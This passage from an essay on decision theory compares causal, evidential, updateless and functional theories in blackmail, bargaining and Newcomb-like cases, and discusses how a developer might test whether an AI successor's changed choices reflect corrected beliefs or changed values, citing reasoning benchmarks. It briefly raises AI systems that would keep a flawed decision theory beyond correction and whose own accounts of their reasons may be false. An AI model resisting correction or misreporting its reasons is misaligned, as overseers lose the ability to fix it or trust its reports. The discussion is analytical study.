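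If the judges know that the counterpart is fixed, the causal and evidential judges build the conceder, because it would get 2 and the refuser would get 0. The updateless judge still goes by the earlier averages and builds the refuser, provided that a reader could have posed as a fixed counterpart, for instance by demanding 8. With a test that no reader could cheat, the best plan beforehand would have been to build a conceder for fixed counterparts and a refuser for everyone else. An updateless judge would follow that plan, which averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5.

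A developer can get a causal predecessor to approve of a refuser by asking early, or to object by asking late. Asking the successor doesn't help much. An updateless refuser would choose a refuser at all three times, so it would never undo the change. But a causal conceder, asked after the readers have predicted, would also choose to remain a conceder.

The predecessor and successor can disagree even if they hold the same theory, because a successor that follows causal decision theory and is committed to refusing will want to be free of that commitment once it knows that its counterpart's behavior is fixed.

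### Rewriting for the future but not the past

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will bind itself to take one box if it can do so before the predictor examines it. Yudkowsky notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that an AI system with free access to its own code can easily do this by rewriting itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is named after the successor that a CDT agent would write in this position.

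*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* follows such an agent through four steps:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. The agent and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

At step 1, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it declines to rewrite itself at step 3, even though its goals are the same, because rewriting itself would no longer cause the copy to do the same.

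The relevant question is whether the rewrite can influence a prediction, regardless of when the prediction is made. Suppose a researcher has copied an agent's original code. She can release a virus that will cost both her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides. If the agent were disposed to rewrite itself to refuse payment, she could learn that from the original code and would not release the virus.

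A CDT agent reasons that the blackmailer is studying its old code, which it can no longer change. If she concludes from that code that the agent will pay, a rewrite that stops it from paying will turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. If the agent is sure that she will reach this conclusion, it would even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a more extreme case. If Newcomb's predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes from every point in the agent's life, so the agent would never have a reason to become a one-boxer for that predictor.

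A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* concludes that a CDT agent can't really fix itself, because the successor it chooses will still ignore correlations that existed before the rewrite. But the CDT agent wouldn't agree that this needs fixing. It got the successor it wanted, which refuses demands from people who study the successor's code and concedes to people who rely on the predecessor's. A developer who asked only for the predecessor's approval might therefore get a successor that anyone who had kept a copy of the old code could easily exploit.

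### What stability is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion. They expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use, but CDT recommends that agents stop using it in future dilemmas of this kind. As far as they know, an FDT agent facing fair problems would never want to change its theory. Even after receiving a blackmailer's letter, it wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay.

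A causal theorist can deny that a good theory must endorse the same acts in advance and at the time of choice. Schwarz explains why in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, using a case from Arif Ahmed. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

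Suppose the agent thinks the predictor expected it to take one box. It knows it will later bet that the prediction was correct, so it should take one box and expect $125. Yet given the same prediction, it would have got $175 by taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. Schwarz replies that the agent can't choose both acts at once. When it picks its boxes, its later bet is like another person's act, and it does as well as it can given that bet. So he sees no flaw in a theory on which the best plan differs from the best individual acts.

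That defence relies on the causal view of what an agent controls, which an updateless theorist will reject. There is also a more general reason not to give self-approval much weight. Suppose a bargaining rule rejects every offer and rates any proposed replacement by how many offers the replacement would reject. The rule is perfectly stable, since no replacement could score higher, but anyone who follows it will never close a deal. A theory's endorsement of its own use therefore doesn't show whether the theory is good or merely resistant to change.

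If an agent would choose to abandon its decision theory, that is also weak evidence against the theory. An FDT agent would have reason to switch if somebody punished agents for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, so their claim about stability depends on the disputed idea of a fair problem. Instability is still useful for forecasting. A CDT agent that can edit its own code and expects to meet agents that can read it probably won't remain a simple CDT agent for long.

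If a decision theory leads its users to keep endorsing it, that can be a reason for caution. Wei Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. He would be content for his future self to follow something like it after concluding, on the best philosophical understanding available, that it was right. But he strongly opposes building it into AI systems that would use it until they decided to stop. If UDT leads its users to endorse it as consistently as its supporters hope, those systems would never stop, even if somebody later found a serious mistake in it. If self-approval were the standard, that permanence would count in favour of the change.

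### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Even if approval in advance can't show which decision theory is correct, it might show which acts are rational. The philosopher David Gauthier argued for something like this. People who break their promises whenever they would gain from it will find that others exclude them from agreements that would benefit everyone. Gauthier thought that most of us are too "translucent" to hide such intentions reliably, so we do better by being truly trustworthy. He then claimed that if a disposition is beneficial to have, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself leaves us worse off. On this view, a refuser that turns down 2 units from a fixed counterpart is acting rationally, because being a refuser had better expected results.

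Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. In his example, two people on a desert island can each see what the other intends. One always carries out his threats and plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he makes himself into one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit agrees that it was rational for the second man to change himself in this way, but denies that it is rational for him to ignore this threat and die for a coconut.

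Gauthier once accepted that it was rational for the man to refuse to hand over the coconut. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit then adds that the disposition had already saved the man's life, so he gained by acquiring it. Rescuers have also just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On the revised view, he should still refuse and die.

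Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be beneficial at the time of acting. That avoids the problem of the man on the island, but it undermines the case for keeping promises. Trustworthiness is beneficial while people are negotiating an agreement. But when the time comes to carry it out, someone who could break their promise quickly and secretly would do better if they weren't trustworthy.

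A refuser faces the same choice about when to judge its policy. If it judges by its prospects at the start, it should refuse every demand for 8. If it judges by its results so far, it should refuse as long as its gains from readers exceed its losses to fixed counterparts, which is the case after one deal of each kind. If it judges only by the policy's effect in its last deal, which is with a fixed counterpart, it should concede.

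Parfit's other main case, which he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, involves a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful, since they convince the robber. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber watched him take the drug and already knows what it does, so the acts do only harm. But they still result from a disposition that was in his interest to have, so Gauthier would have to call them rational.

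This objection is powerful against Gauthier's general claim but weaker against a refuser. The drugged man could have had the same protection without burning anything, because the robber was responding to his condition and not to those particular acts. A reader responds to the refusal she foresees, so an agent can't keep his protection against accurate readers while planning to accept their demands.

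Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan that applies to a predecessor's approval. Gauthier originally started from the theory that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, and argued that this theory tells us to believe his own instead. Kagan replied that if the first theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict, and that if the first theory is false, what it tells us to believe is irrelevant. In the same way, a causal predecessor's decision to build an updateless successor can't prove that UDT is correct. It could still show that the successor will get more of what the predecessor wants, which matters more to many developers.

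Justin Fisher defends a different version of Gauthier's idea in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer it to CDT, and proposes asking which theory better serves the purposes for which people use a notion of rationality. Those purposes differ, so this test may not be neutral, though it sounds more neutral than self-approval. Somebody deciding whom to trust with a negotiation may care most about dispositions, while somebody advising a bargainer who already faces a demand may care only about the act.

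### Schwarz's objection to functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues against FDT by distinguishing useful dispositions from rational acts. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that you will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses, because an agent that refuses is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the blackmail has already happened and you can no longer avoid it. He accepts that people known to be irrational in this way might do better overall, but he regards that as a familiar fact about irrationality, not a reason to redefine it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

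Schwarz also separates two measures of success. Once the blackmail has happened, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. Over a lifetime, the FDT agent may do better because it receives fewer threats. Schwarz thinks the lifetime measure answers an engineer's question about which agent to build. He agrees that this is a sensible question, but he doesn't think the answer tells an agent what to do.

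Schwarz also does not think FDT is always the engineer's best choice. An FDT agent considers what would follow if *FDT in general* recommended an act, which can include much more than the effects of the agent's own disposition. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable. The man's father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he ends up much worse off than a CDT agent in his place. One reader objected that the story is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike. Schwarz replied that he meant only that they probably would.

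Yudkowsky and Soares's paper already contained a general answer to this kind of criticism. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had, since this brings the same benefits without the drawbacks of binding. They add that even a causal theorist would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be strange for the theorist to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse.

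James Joyce, a causal theorist, had already answered the point about the daughter in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Joyce's character Rachel, who took the extra $1,000, admits that she wishes she were the same type as Irene, who refused it and got rich. But Rachel says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky replies that the prize depends only on the choice, so if Rachel envies Irene's choice, she should make it herself. The two sides are then back to disputing why one-boxers are rich.

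In an exchange published by MIRI, the research institute behind much of the work on FDT, a commenter put a milder version of the objection to Soares. The commenter said that FDT may be best in advance, but that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best now. Soares replied that any CDT agent should commit to FDT's recommendations for problems that begin in its future. He has also made stronger commitments that cover problems that began in his past. He says he can act as he would have committed to act without any special ritual, and he compares people who can't do this to those who lack the will to follow the correct moral theory.

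That comparison assumes that the difficulty is one of willpower, but Schwarz thinks that paying is right. Schwarz disagrees with Levinstein and Soares, who name Gauthier as a forerunner, about whether an agent's choice includes the output that a predictor works out. Levinstein and Soares think it does, so they count refusing as part of what keeps blackmailers away, while Schwarz thinks it doesn't and sees refusing as a harmful after-effect of a useful disposition.

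For a developer, the practical difference is smaller than the argument suggests, because Schwarz would also build an agent that resists blackmail. He would do so by giving a CDT agent different desires. A vengeful agent would rather bring a blackmailer down than pay her, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the running example, a CDT agent that gets 3 units of satisfaction from thwarting a demand for 8 will refuse it, since accepting would leave it only 2.

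MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, reaches a related position from Gauthier's side. He argues that it is rational to adopt a different aim when doing so would advance the original one. A bargainer that wanted only its own share could then rationally come to want revenge, and would later refuse a fixed counterpart because it preferred to.

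## When a change of decision theory is a change of values

A CDT agent that enjoys thwarting bullies will refuse the same demand as an updateless agent, so a change in desires can have the effect that people usually credit to a change in decision theory. Perhaps part of the difference between the theories is a difference in desires. If so, a more updateless successor may reason neither better nor worse than its predecessor, but want something different. Nobody could then call the change an improvement without saying whose desires count.

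### Caring about a deal that isn't happening

When an agent in the running example learns that its counterpart is fixed, ordinary updating leads it to stop considering how it would have done against a reader. But it might still care about that situation to some degree, even though it knows no reader is present. The caring weight, w, measures how much, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as before it learned anything).

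Refusing loses 2 units in the fixed situation, which had a probability of 1 − q at the start. It gains 3 units in the reader situation, which had a probability of q, because a reader offers a refuser 5 and leaves a conceder with 2. The agent therefore refuses when:

3 × w × q > 2 × (1 − q)

w > 2(1 − q) / (3q)

| Share of readers (q) | The agent refuses if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
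| 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |

When w is 1, the agent refuses whenever q is above 0.4, as an updateless agent does. When w is 0, it always concedes, as an updating agent does. When w is 0.5, it behaves like neither, since it concedes when q is 0.5 and refuses when q is 0.6.

The formula also assumes that the agent treats its answer as settling what a reader would have predicted. An EDT agent can accept this because its answer is evidence about such predictions. A CDT agent that hasn't bound itself can't accept it, so it concedes no matter how large w is. Concern for the other situation can therefore replace updatelessness but not acausal reasoning.

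Wei Dai varies the counterfactual mugging to show that a slight loss of concern can reverse a choice. With the usual stakes of $10,000 and $100, the agent pays if w is above 0.01. Dai cuts the prize to $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, since a policy of paying gains it 50 cents on average, but an agent with less concern now pays only if w is above 100/101, or about 0.99. An agent with a w of 0.98 therefore pays in the first version and refuses in the second.

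Tests with very lopsided stakes are therefore a poor measure of how updateless a successor has become. If nine in ten counterparts are readers, an agent with a w of only 0.08 refuses just as firmly as one with a w of 1.

Dai also considers an agent whose concern for other people never changes but whose concern for itself shifts with each observation. A bargainer like this might refuse a fixed counterpart's demand when the proceeds go to charity and accept the same demand when it keeps the proceeds. It would then look updateless only when bargaining for charity.

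### Probabilities as degrees of caring

The formula multiplies w by q, so an observer can't infer either one separately from an agent's choices. An agent that believes q is 0.5 and has a w of 0.8 will answer every demand in the running example the same way as an agent that believes q is about 0.44 and has a w of 1. The first agent differs from a standard updateless agent in what it cares about, while the second differs only in what it believes.

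One might hope to find out which is which by looking more closely, but some people doubt that belief and concern are separate at the deepest level. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four accounts of the probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before it has observed anything:

- Only one world is real, and the probabilities are beliefs about which one.
- All the worlds are real, and the probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
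- Some worlds are more real than others, and the probabilities say how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the probabilities say how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai leans towards the fourth account. All four need some starting numbers that no evidence could support, and he finds this easier to accept if the numbers express values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The post *PSA* (2026) calls the third account "reality fluid" and the fourth a "caring measure". On the fourth account, an agent that updates stops caring about the worlds that conflict with its evidence but doesn't rule them out, which is what happens when w falls from 1 to 0.

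A commenter objected that this seems to license wishful thinking, because if no fact determines which worlds matter, someone could choose to care only about those where everything turns out well. The reply was that people don't care that way. Somebody who heard a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all her savings into lottery tickets, because she already cares more about orderly worlds, where buying tickets is a bad idea. *PSA* still describes the caring measure as unmotivated, since it seems wrong for probabilities to depend entirely on preferences.

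Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, considers the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world splits when someone makes a measurement and every possible outcome occurs in some branch. An experimenter who accepts this knows exactly what will happen, so her probabilities can't express ignorance. Greaves reads them as the degrees to which the experimenter cares about each of her future branches. But she thinks a rational experimenter can't choose these degrees freely and must care about the branches in the proportions that quantum theory supplies.

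This supports updateless bargaining less than it might seem to. Greaves thinks the experimenter should care about all the branches for the same reason that anyone cares about her own future. Once the experimenter has seen one result, the branches with other results are no longer in her future. The bargainer is in the same position once it learns that its counterpart is fixed, so Greaves's reason for caring no longer applies to the reader situation.

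Values can affect betting odds even in a small experiment. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin, wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory after each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between two bets. One gives her a chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If she thinks two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If she thinks repeating an identical experience adds nothing, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382. Even if she knows everything about the experiment, she can't name her odds without a view about the value of repeated experiences.

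In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi treats how much to care about which worlds as a question of moral philosophy. He says he would find it about as compelling to weight worlds by how dramatic they are as by how simple their laws are. Yet he thinks someone who gives even odds that Bigfoot is in the next room is wrong in some important sense, and he still uses ordinary probabilities for ordinary questions such as whether it will rain.

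The share of readers among an agent's counterparts is also an ordinary factual question. An agent that puts q at 0.9 when half its counterparts are readers has made a mistake, whatever probabilities turn out to be. The caring measure makes it plausible that w is a matter of values, but an estimate of q can still be wrong.

### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

The fall in w as an agent learns its situation resembles ordinary selfishness. Both depend on indexical values, meaning values that refer to "me", "now" or "the world I am in", so what they favour depends on who holds them and where. Dai (2023) points out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that such values tend to undermine themselves, because an agent that has them will often want to change them. UDT avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, though people seem to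 have many.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent values only its own perceptions. The second starts with a detailed description of itself and always values whoever fits it. The third begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. The first and third refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging and would want to rewrite themselves. The second is stable, but people aren't born with such a description in their brains.

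A commenter gives an example of the instability that involves no predictor. An agent is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish agent that expects to be either copy with equal probability values the first option at 0.5 and the second at 1, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units. Afterwards, the chooser knows which copy it is and takes the 1 unit for itself. The original agent would have liked to prevent its later self from coming to care only about its own copy.

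Dai sees three possible responses. The agent could freeze its present values so that later observations don't change them. It could return to its earlier values, on the grounds that observations should never have changed them. Or it could keep a theory that updates, perhaps because it values having a decision theory that doesn't feel too alien. He expects an AI system that judges itself by its own decision theory to freeze its values. People also judge themselves by philosophical argument, so they might choose differently, and Dai doesn't know which response is right.

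The responses affect a bargainer differently. Suppose the bargainer no longer cares about the reader situation because it has already learned that today's counterpart is fixed. If it freezes its values now, it will still concede today, but it will keep caring about situations that it rules out in later deals. If it rewinds them, it will refuse today as well.

As with choosing a prior, it is hard to say how far back an updateless person's point of view should go. Dai imagines someone who decides to be updateless from the point of view he had when he first took the idea seriously. He could equally ask what he would have resolved at 15, had he known about it. Someone who goes back to before his first observation isn't selfish at all, because he doesn't yet know who he is.

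Freezing also has a drawback. If a later self is a different agent with different values, preventing those values from forming looks a little like brainwashing. A developer can't brainwash a successor that doesn't exist yet, but she does choose the values it starts with, and she may not notice this if she calls her decision a choice of decision theory.

### Disagreeing about what the agent is

Acausal reasoning needs a different explanation, because a CDT agent won't refuse however much it cares about the reader situation. Sylvester Kollin attributes the disagreement to what each theory takes an agent to be. He classifies decision theories by whether they reason causally or evidentially and whether they update, but also by whether they treat the agent as a particular physical thing or as an algorithm that may be running in several places. In this scheme, FDT is updateless CDT for an agent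 that is an algorithm.

Kollin thinks the question of what an agent is doesn't really belong to decision theory. In the twin dilemma, an FDT agent regards the twin as another instance of itself, while a CDT agent regards the twin as someone else in another room. He concludes that the two agents face different problems and that comparing their winnings can't show which theory is better.

He supports this with a deliberately silly rival, genetic decision theory, which holds that an agent is its genes. When a follower of this theory plays against her identical twin, she believes they are a single agent and must choose alike, so she cooperates. If her twin thinks the same way, they both do better than two CDT agents would. Nobody would take their success as evidence that people are their genes. Kollin argues that FDT's success in the twin dilemma is equally poor evidence that agents are algorithms.

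Several commenters replied that the genetic view fails because it predicts behaviour badly, which one can check without settling any question in decision theory. Identical twins often make different choices, and a follower of genetic decision theory whose twin follows CDT will cooperate and get nothing. One commenter thought CDT fails the same check, because a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem is deluded about whether copies of it exist.

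Kollin accepts the point about genes. He thinks some views of agency are more reasonable than others, and that people should argue about predictive accuracy instead of winnings. But he denies that the CDT agent is deluded. In his view, the agent can fully accept that the predictor has an exact copy of it and still not care, because it can't affect the copy.

As that reply shows, a judge can use predictive accuracy to rule out the genetic view. The same test would rule out a bargaining system that expected its copies to act independently when they had nearly always acted alike. But if a CDT agent and an FDT agent both predict that the twin will match them nine times in ten, the judge can't use accuracy to choose between them.

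Kollin also compares FDT and CDT to two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure but disagree about which beings are conscious. The utilitarians will recommend different acts, but we learn nothing about ethics from the difference. The comparison supports his claim that the theories' results are hard to compare, but it doesn't show that the theories differ in values. Two people with exactly the same values may disagree about whether fish feel pain, which is a very difficult factual question.

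One commenter treated the issue as a question of values, asking which systems the agent should care about. On that reading, a prisoner who cares about his family stays silent to protect his twin. But an FDT agent may cooperate with its twin only to make itself richer.

Cooperating with a copy doesn't show that an agent thinks of itself as an algorithm. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* points out that someone could regard agents as purely physical things, follow EDT, and still cooperate, because her own choice is good evidence about her copy's.

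### Same behaviour, different reasons

The formula for w shows that an agent with enough concern for the reader situation will act like an updateless agent, but not that updateless agents have this concern. One refuser may care about how it would have done against a reader, while another may have no interest in that situation but think it rational to keep to the best policy. Some set of preferences can explain almost any pattern of choices, so finding one that fits is weak evidence that the agent's values are responsible.

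*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, by DiGiovanni, separates the question of how an agent should form its beliefs from the question of what it should maximise given those beliefs. The caring measure combines the two. An updating agent and an updateless one could therefore agree about every fact and every value and still differ over what to maximise.

DiGiovanni also objects to adjusting beliefs to suit a decision theory. He says it would be strange if the probability someone assigns to a state of the world depended on whether she was selfish. This is a good reason to distinguish w from q wherever possible, even though they have the same effect on behaviour.

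In an exchange with Dai, DiGiovanni doubts that the conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves is a conflict of values. Dai is puzzled that the earlier self would want to overrule the later self, which knows more, if the agent cares only about the one real world. He says this would make more sense if the agent's values had changed. DiGiovanni replies that the later self has different incentives because of what it has learned, and that it would be confusing to call this a difference in values.

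The running example supports DiGiovanni here. Before the meeting, the agent wants as many units as possible from the deal it will actually get, and it still wants that when it learns that its counterpart is fixed. Saying that its w has fallen from 1 to 0 describes the same agent in other terms.

Rejecting UDT doesn't require selfishness either. A negotiator who gives everything she earns to famine relief may still accept 2 units from a fixed counterpart, because those units will feed people and a better result in an imaginary deal will not. DiGiovanni says he intrinsically cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as though he cared about other worlds. Dai admits that an altruist could think this way but finds it a strange kind of altruism.

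Dai also worries that updating may soon become rare. Agents that can modify themselves, and their descendants, will often have reason to become updateless. If updating is correct, it seems odd that almost nobody will do it. DiGiovanni doesn't find this odd, because those agents' predecessors will have bound them to be updateless, and he has not been bound in this way. A developer who finds that most successful AI systems are updateless should be similarly cautious about treating this as evidence that updatelessness is correct, since it may only reflect earlier systems' preferences about their successors.

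One defender of FDT also rejects the explanation in terms of values. He calls it a formal trick because, he argues, nobody would care about an alternative situation without believing, at gut level, that it was real in some way. He thinks FDT's advice to someone already being blackmailed depends on unusual claims about reality, and that FDT's supporters should say so.

In an interview published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentions one such claim, that a hitchhiker deciding whether to pay his rescuer might really be a figure in the mind of someone predicting him. This resembles Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, in which the chooser may be a simulation. Christiano describes disagreement about this claim as factual. He thinks much of the remaining dispute over updatelessness is about how to use words like "right".

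His suggestion works in the running example even if the agent doesn't care about unreal situations. Suppose an agent cares only about what the real agent earns, but thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a reader's model of that agent. If it is the model, refusing will get the real agent 5 instead of 2. If it is the real agent and its counterpart is fixed, it will lose 2 by refusing. Even a CDT agent would therefore refuse, because refusing is better by half a unit on average, the same advantage that an updateless agent sees when q is 0.5.

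### Telling a value change from a correction

Suppose a predecessor conceded to fixed counterparts when q was 0.5, and its successor refuses them. The successor may refuse because it cares more about the reader situation, with a w above 0.67. Or it may have the same w as its predecessor, say 0.5, but think that q is 0.6. It may also suspect that it is inside a reader's model, or dislike unequal deals. A developer can distinguish these explanations by changing what the successor knows or whom it faces.

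| Why the successor refuses | It learns that q is 0.5 | It learns that it isn't inside a model | No counterpart can predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about the reader situation | refuses | refuses | concedes |
| It thinks that q is 0.6 | concedes | refuses | concedes |
| It suspects that it is inside a model | refuses | concedes | concedes |
| It dislikes unequal deals | refuses | refuses | refuses |

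If the successor thinks that q is 0.6, it disagrees with its predecessor about a fact the developer can check, and its values have not changed. If the true figure is 0.6, the successor has corrected its predecessor's mistake, and the predecessor would agree by its own standards. If it is 0.5, the successor has made a new mistake.

The test with no predictors is especially useful for detecting spite or a taste for equality, because no theory discussed so far recommends refusing 2 units when nobody could have predicted the refusal and nobody will hear of it. The test in the middle column may be impossible to run properly, because a good enough model would also be assured that it wasn't a model.

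The table can't distinguish an agent that cares fully about the reader situation from one that follows UDT on principle. Varying the size of the demand helps a little. Let k be the amount that a demand leaves for the agent, and suppose readers would make the same demand of anyone who would accept it. At q = 0.5, the agent refuses as long as k is below 5w/(1 + w). A strict follower of UDT therefore refuses anything less than 2.5 units, while an agent that updates accepts any amount. If a successor switches at about 1.67, its w is 0.5. UDT has no parameter like w, so a stable switching point between 0 and 2.5 suggests the agent is weighing one concern against another, provided it knows q and isn't just inconsistent.

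Whose money is at stake can also be revealing. If the successor refuses on behalf of a charity but concedes on its own behalf, as Dai's two-part agent would, the most likely explanation is that it cares about the two differently, because a principle about which policy to follow would apply to both.

The copying case tests for indexical values more directly. A developer can ask a system, before it is copied, whether the chooser should take 1 unit for itself or give 2 to the other copy, then ask the chooser the same question after copying. If the predecessor's answer changes and the successor's doesn't, the successor has less self-centred values, or at least more stable ones. This is only indirect evidence about w, since an agent could care about a real copy and still have no interest in a deal that never took place.

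Acausal reasoning has to be tested for separately, because an agent that cares a little about its twin can act the same way without it. In the twin dilemma, cooperating costs an agent $1,000 and gives its twin an extra $1,000,000, whatever the twin does. A CDT agent will therefore cooperate if it values the twin's money at more than a thousandth of its own. To separate the motives, the developer could have a coin toss decide the twin's move. An agent that cares enough about its twin will still cooperate, since the twin still gains the million. An acausal reasoner that wants only its own money will defect, because its choice is no longer evidence about the twin's.

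The developer should also ask each system to forecast what its copies will do. If the predecessor defected because it expected them to act independently, showing it the record should change both its forecast and its choice. The successor's cooperation would then count as a correction. If the predecessor forecast its copies accurately and defected anyway, any mistake it made wasn't in its forecast.

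The successor's account of its reasons is useful but may be inaccurate. If a system says it refuses because readers are common, it should start conceding when it learns that they are rare. If it doesn't, its claim is false. A developer can also show the successor's reasons to the predecessor. If the predecessor recognises an error in its own calculations, that is good evidence of a correction. If it is merely persuaded to adopt the successor's way of thinking, the evidence is weaker, because an argument can change what someone cares about as well as what they believe.

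Some cases will remain unclear even with all this evidence. A successor might say its predecessor was wrong to stop caring about the reader situation, much as a person might decide she was wrong to let her values narrow. She would see this as correcting a mistake, but someone who didn't share her new values would see it as a change of values.

A developer may not need to decide between them if she knows what she wants the system to do for her. Suppose her company will run 1,000 copies in 1,000 separate deals, and half the counterparts are readers who will study the policy she chooses. Refusers will bring in about 2,500 units and conceders 2,000. The deals with readers are real and she will receive the proceeds, so she has an ordinary reason to want a bargainer that takes them into account. A copy that cares only about its own deal has narrower aims than hers. If she instead needs a system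 to negotiate a single treaty, and she already knows that the other side is fixed, no other deals can make up for a refusal. She will then want the refuser only if she cares about how the talks would have gone with a different counterpart, or accepts UDT for some other reason.

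## Testing an AI system's competence apart from its allegiance

A developer can check how well a system and its successor each reason, even without being able to tell whether the successor has corrected its predecessor's mistake or only come to want something else. CDT and EDT agents disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem but agree about what each theory recommends, so an examiner can test whether a system knows those recommendations without favoring either theory.

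### Questions with and without agreed answers

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tests capability and attitude separately. The capability questions have objectively correct answers. A typical one describes a scenario and asks what CDT would recommend. The attitude questions have no agreed answer. One mentions a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and asks whether, given this information, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT.

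The running example could supply one question of each kind. Suppose a bargainer that has made no commitments faces a demand for 8 from a counterpart it knows to be fixed. "What does CDT recommend?" is a capability question, and the answer is to accept. "Should the bargainer accept?" is an attitude question.

The dataset, now called DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right, and a perfect reasoner should get all or nearly all of them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gets 98%, or about eight mistakes. The test can still detect a successor that has become worse at this kind of reasoning, but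 it is no longer much help in telling which of two leading systems is better.

This kind of competence helps a bargainer whichever theory it follows, because a bargainer has to predict what its counterparts will do. A CDT agent proposing how to split $10 needs to know that an updateless responder may reject a low offer, even if the CDT agent thinks rejecting it would be irrational.

But reasoning well about a theory isn't the same as bargaining well. One EDT agent in the twin dilemma might always work out that EDT recommends cooperating, while another often gets confused and defects. The first is clearly more competent, but a CDT judge will think the second chooses better, since she thinks each defection gains it $1,000. Where the theories conflict, making an agent better at applying its theory is an improvement only to someone who accepts that theory.

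### Judging arguments

A system could know what every decision theory recommends and still be poor at judging the arguments between them. In November 2025, Oesterheld, Cooper and their colleagues offered other researchers a dataset for testing the ability to judge arguments, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. It is based on the idea that experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about whether a particular argument is good. Each entry contains a position, a critique of it, and an expert's ratings of the critique on seven criteria, including its correctness, its clarity and how central a point it attacks. The dataset had over 1,000 rated critiques, but few concerned decision theory. Each critique took from several minutes to more than half an hour to rate.

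By August 2026 the collection, renamed LMCA, had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. A model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. Because the experts don't fully agree with one another, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score about 85 out of 100. The best models still scored well below that.

This test is harder to keep neutral than DTBench. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, and a rater who finds "Why ain'cha rich?" persuasive may give high marks to critiques that rely on it. Several colleagues rated some of the same arguments and spent about eight hours discussing their disagreements about 50 of them. That should remove many individual quirks, but it can't remove an opinion that all the raters share.

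A third test, ACCoRD, avoids the problem by checking only for consistency. For example, it compares the probability that one instance of a model gives for A with the probability that another gives for both A and B, which shouldn't be higher. A bargainer that puts the chance of meeting a reader at 30%, and the chance of meeting a reader who will offer 5 at 40%, is mistaken by the standards of every theory considered here. But a bargainer can be consistent and still be wrong about how common readers are.

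### What current models favour

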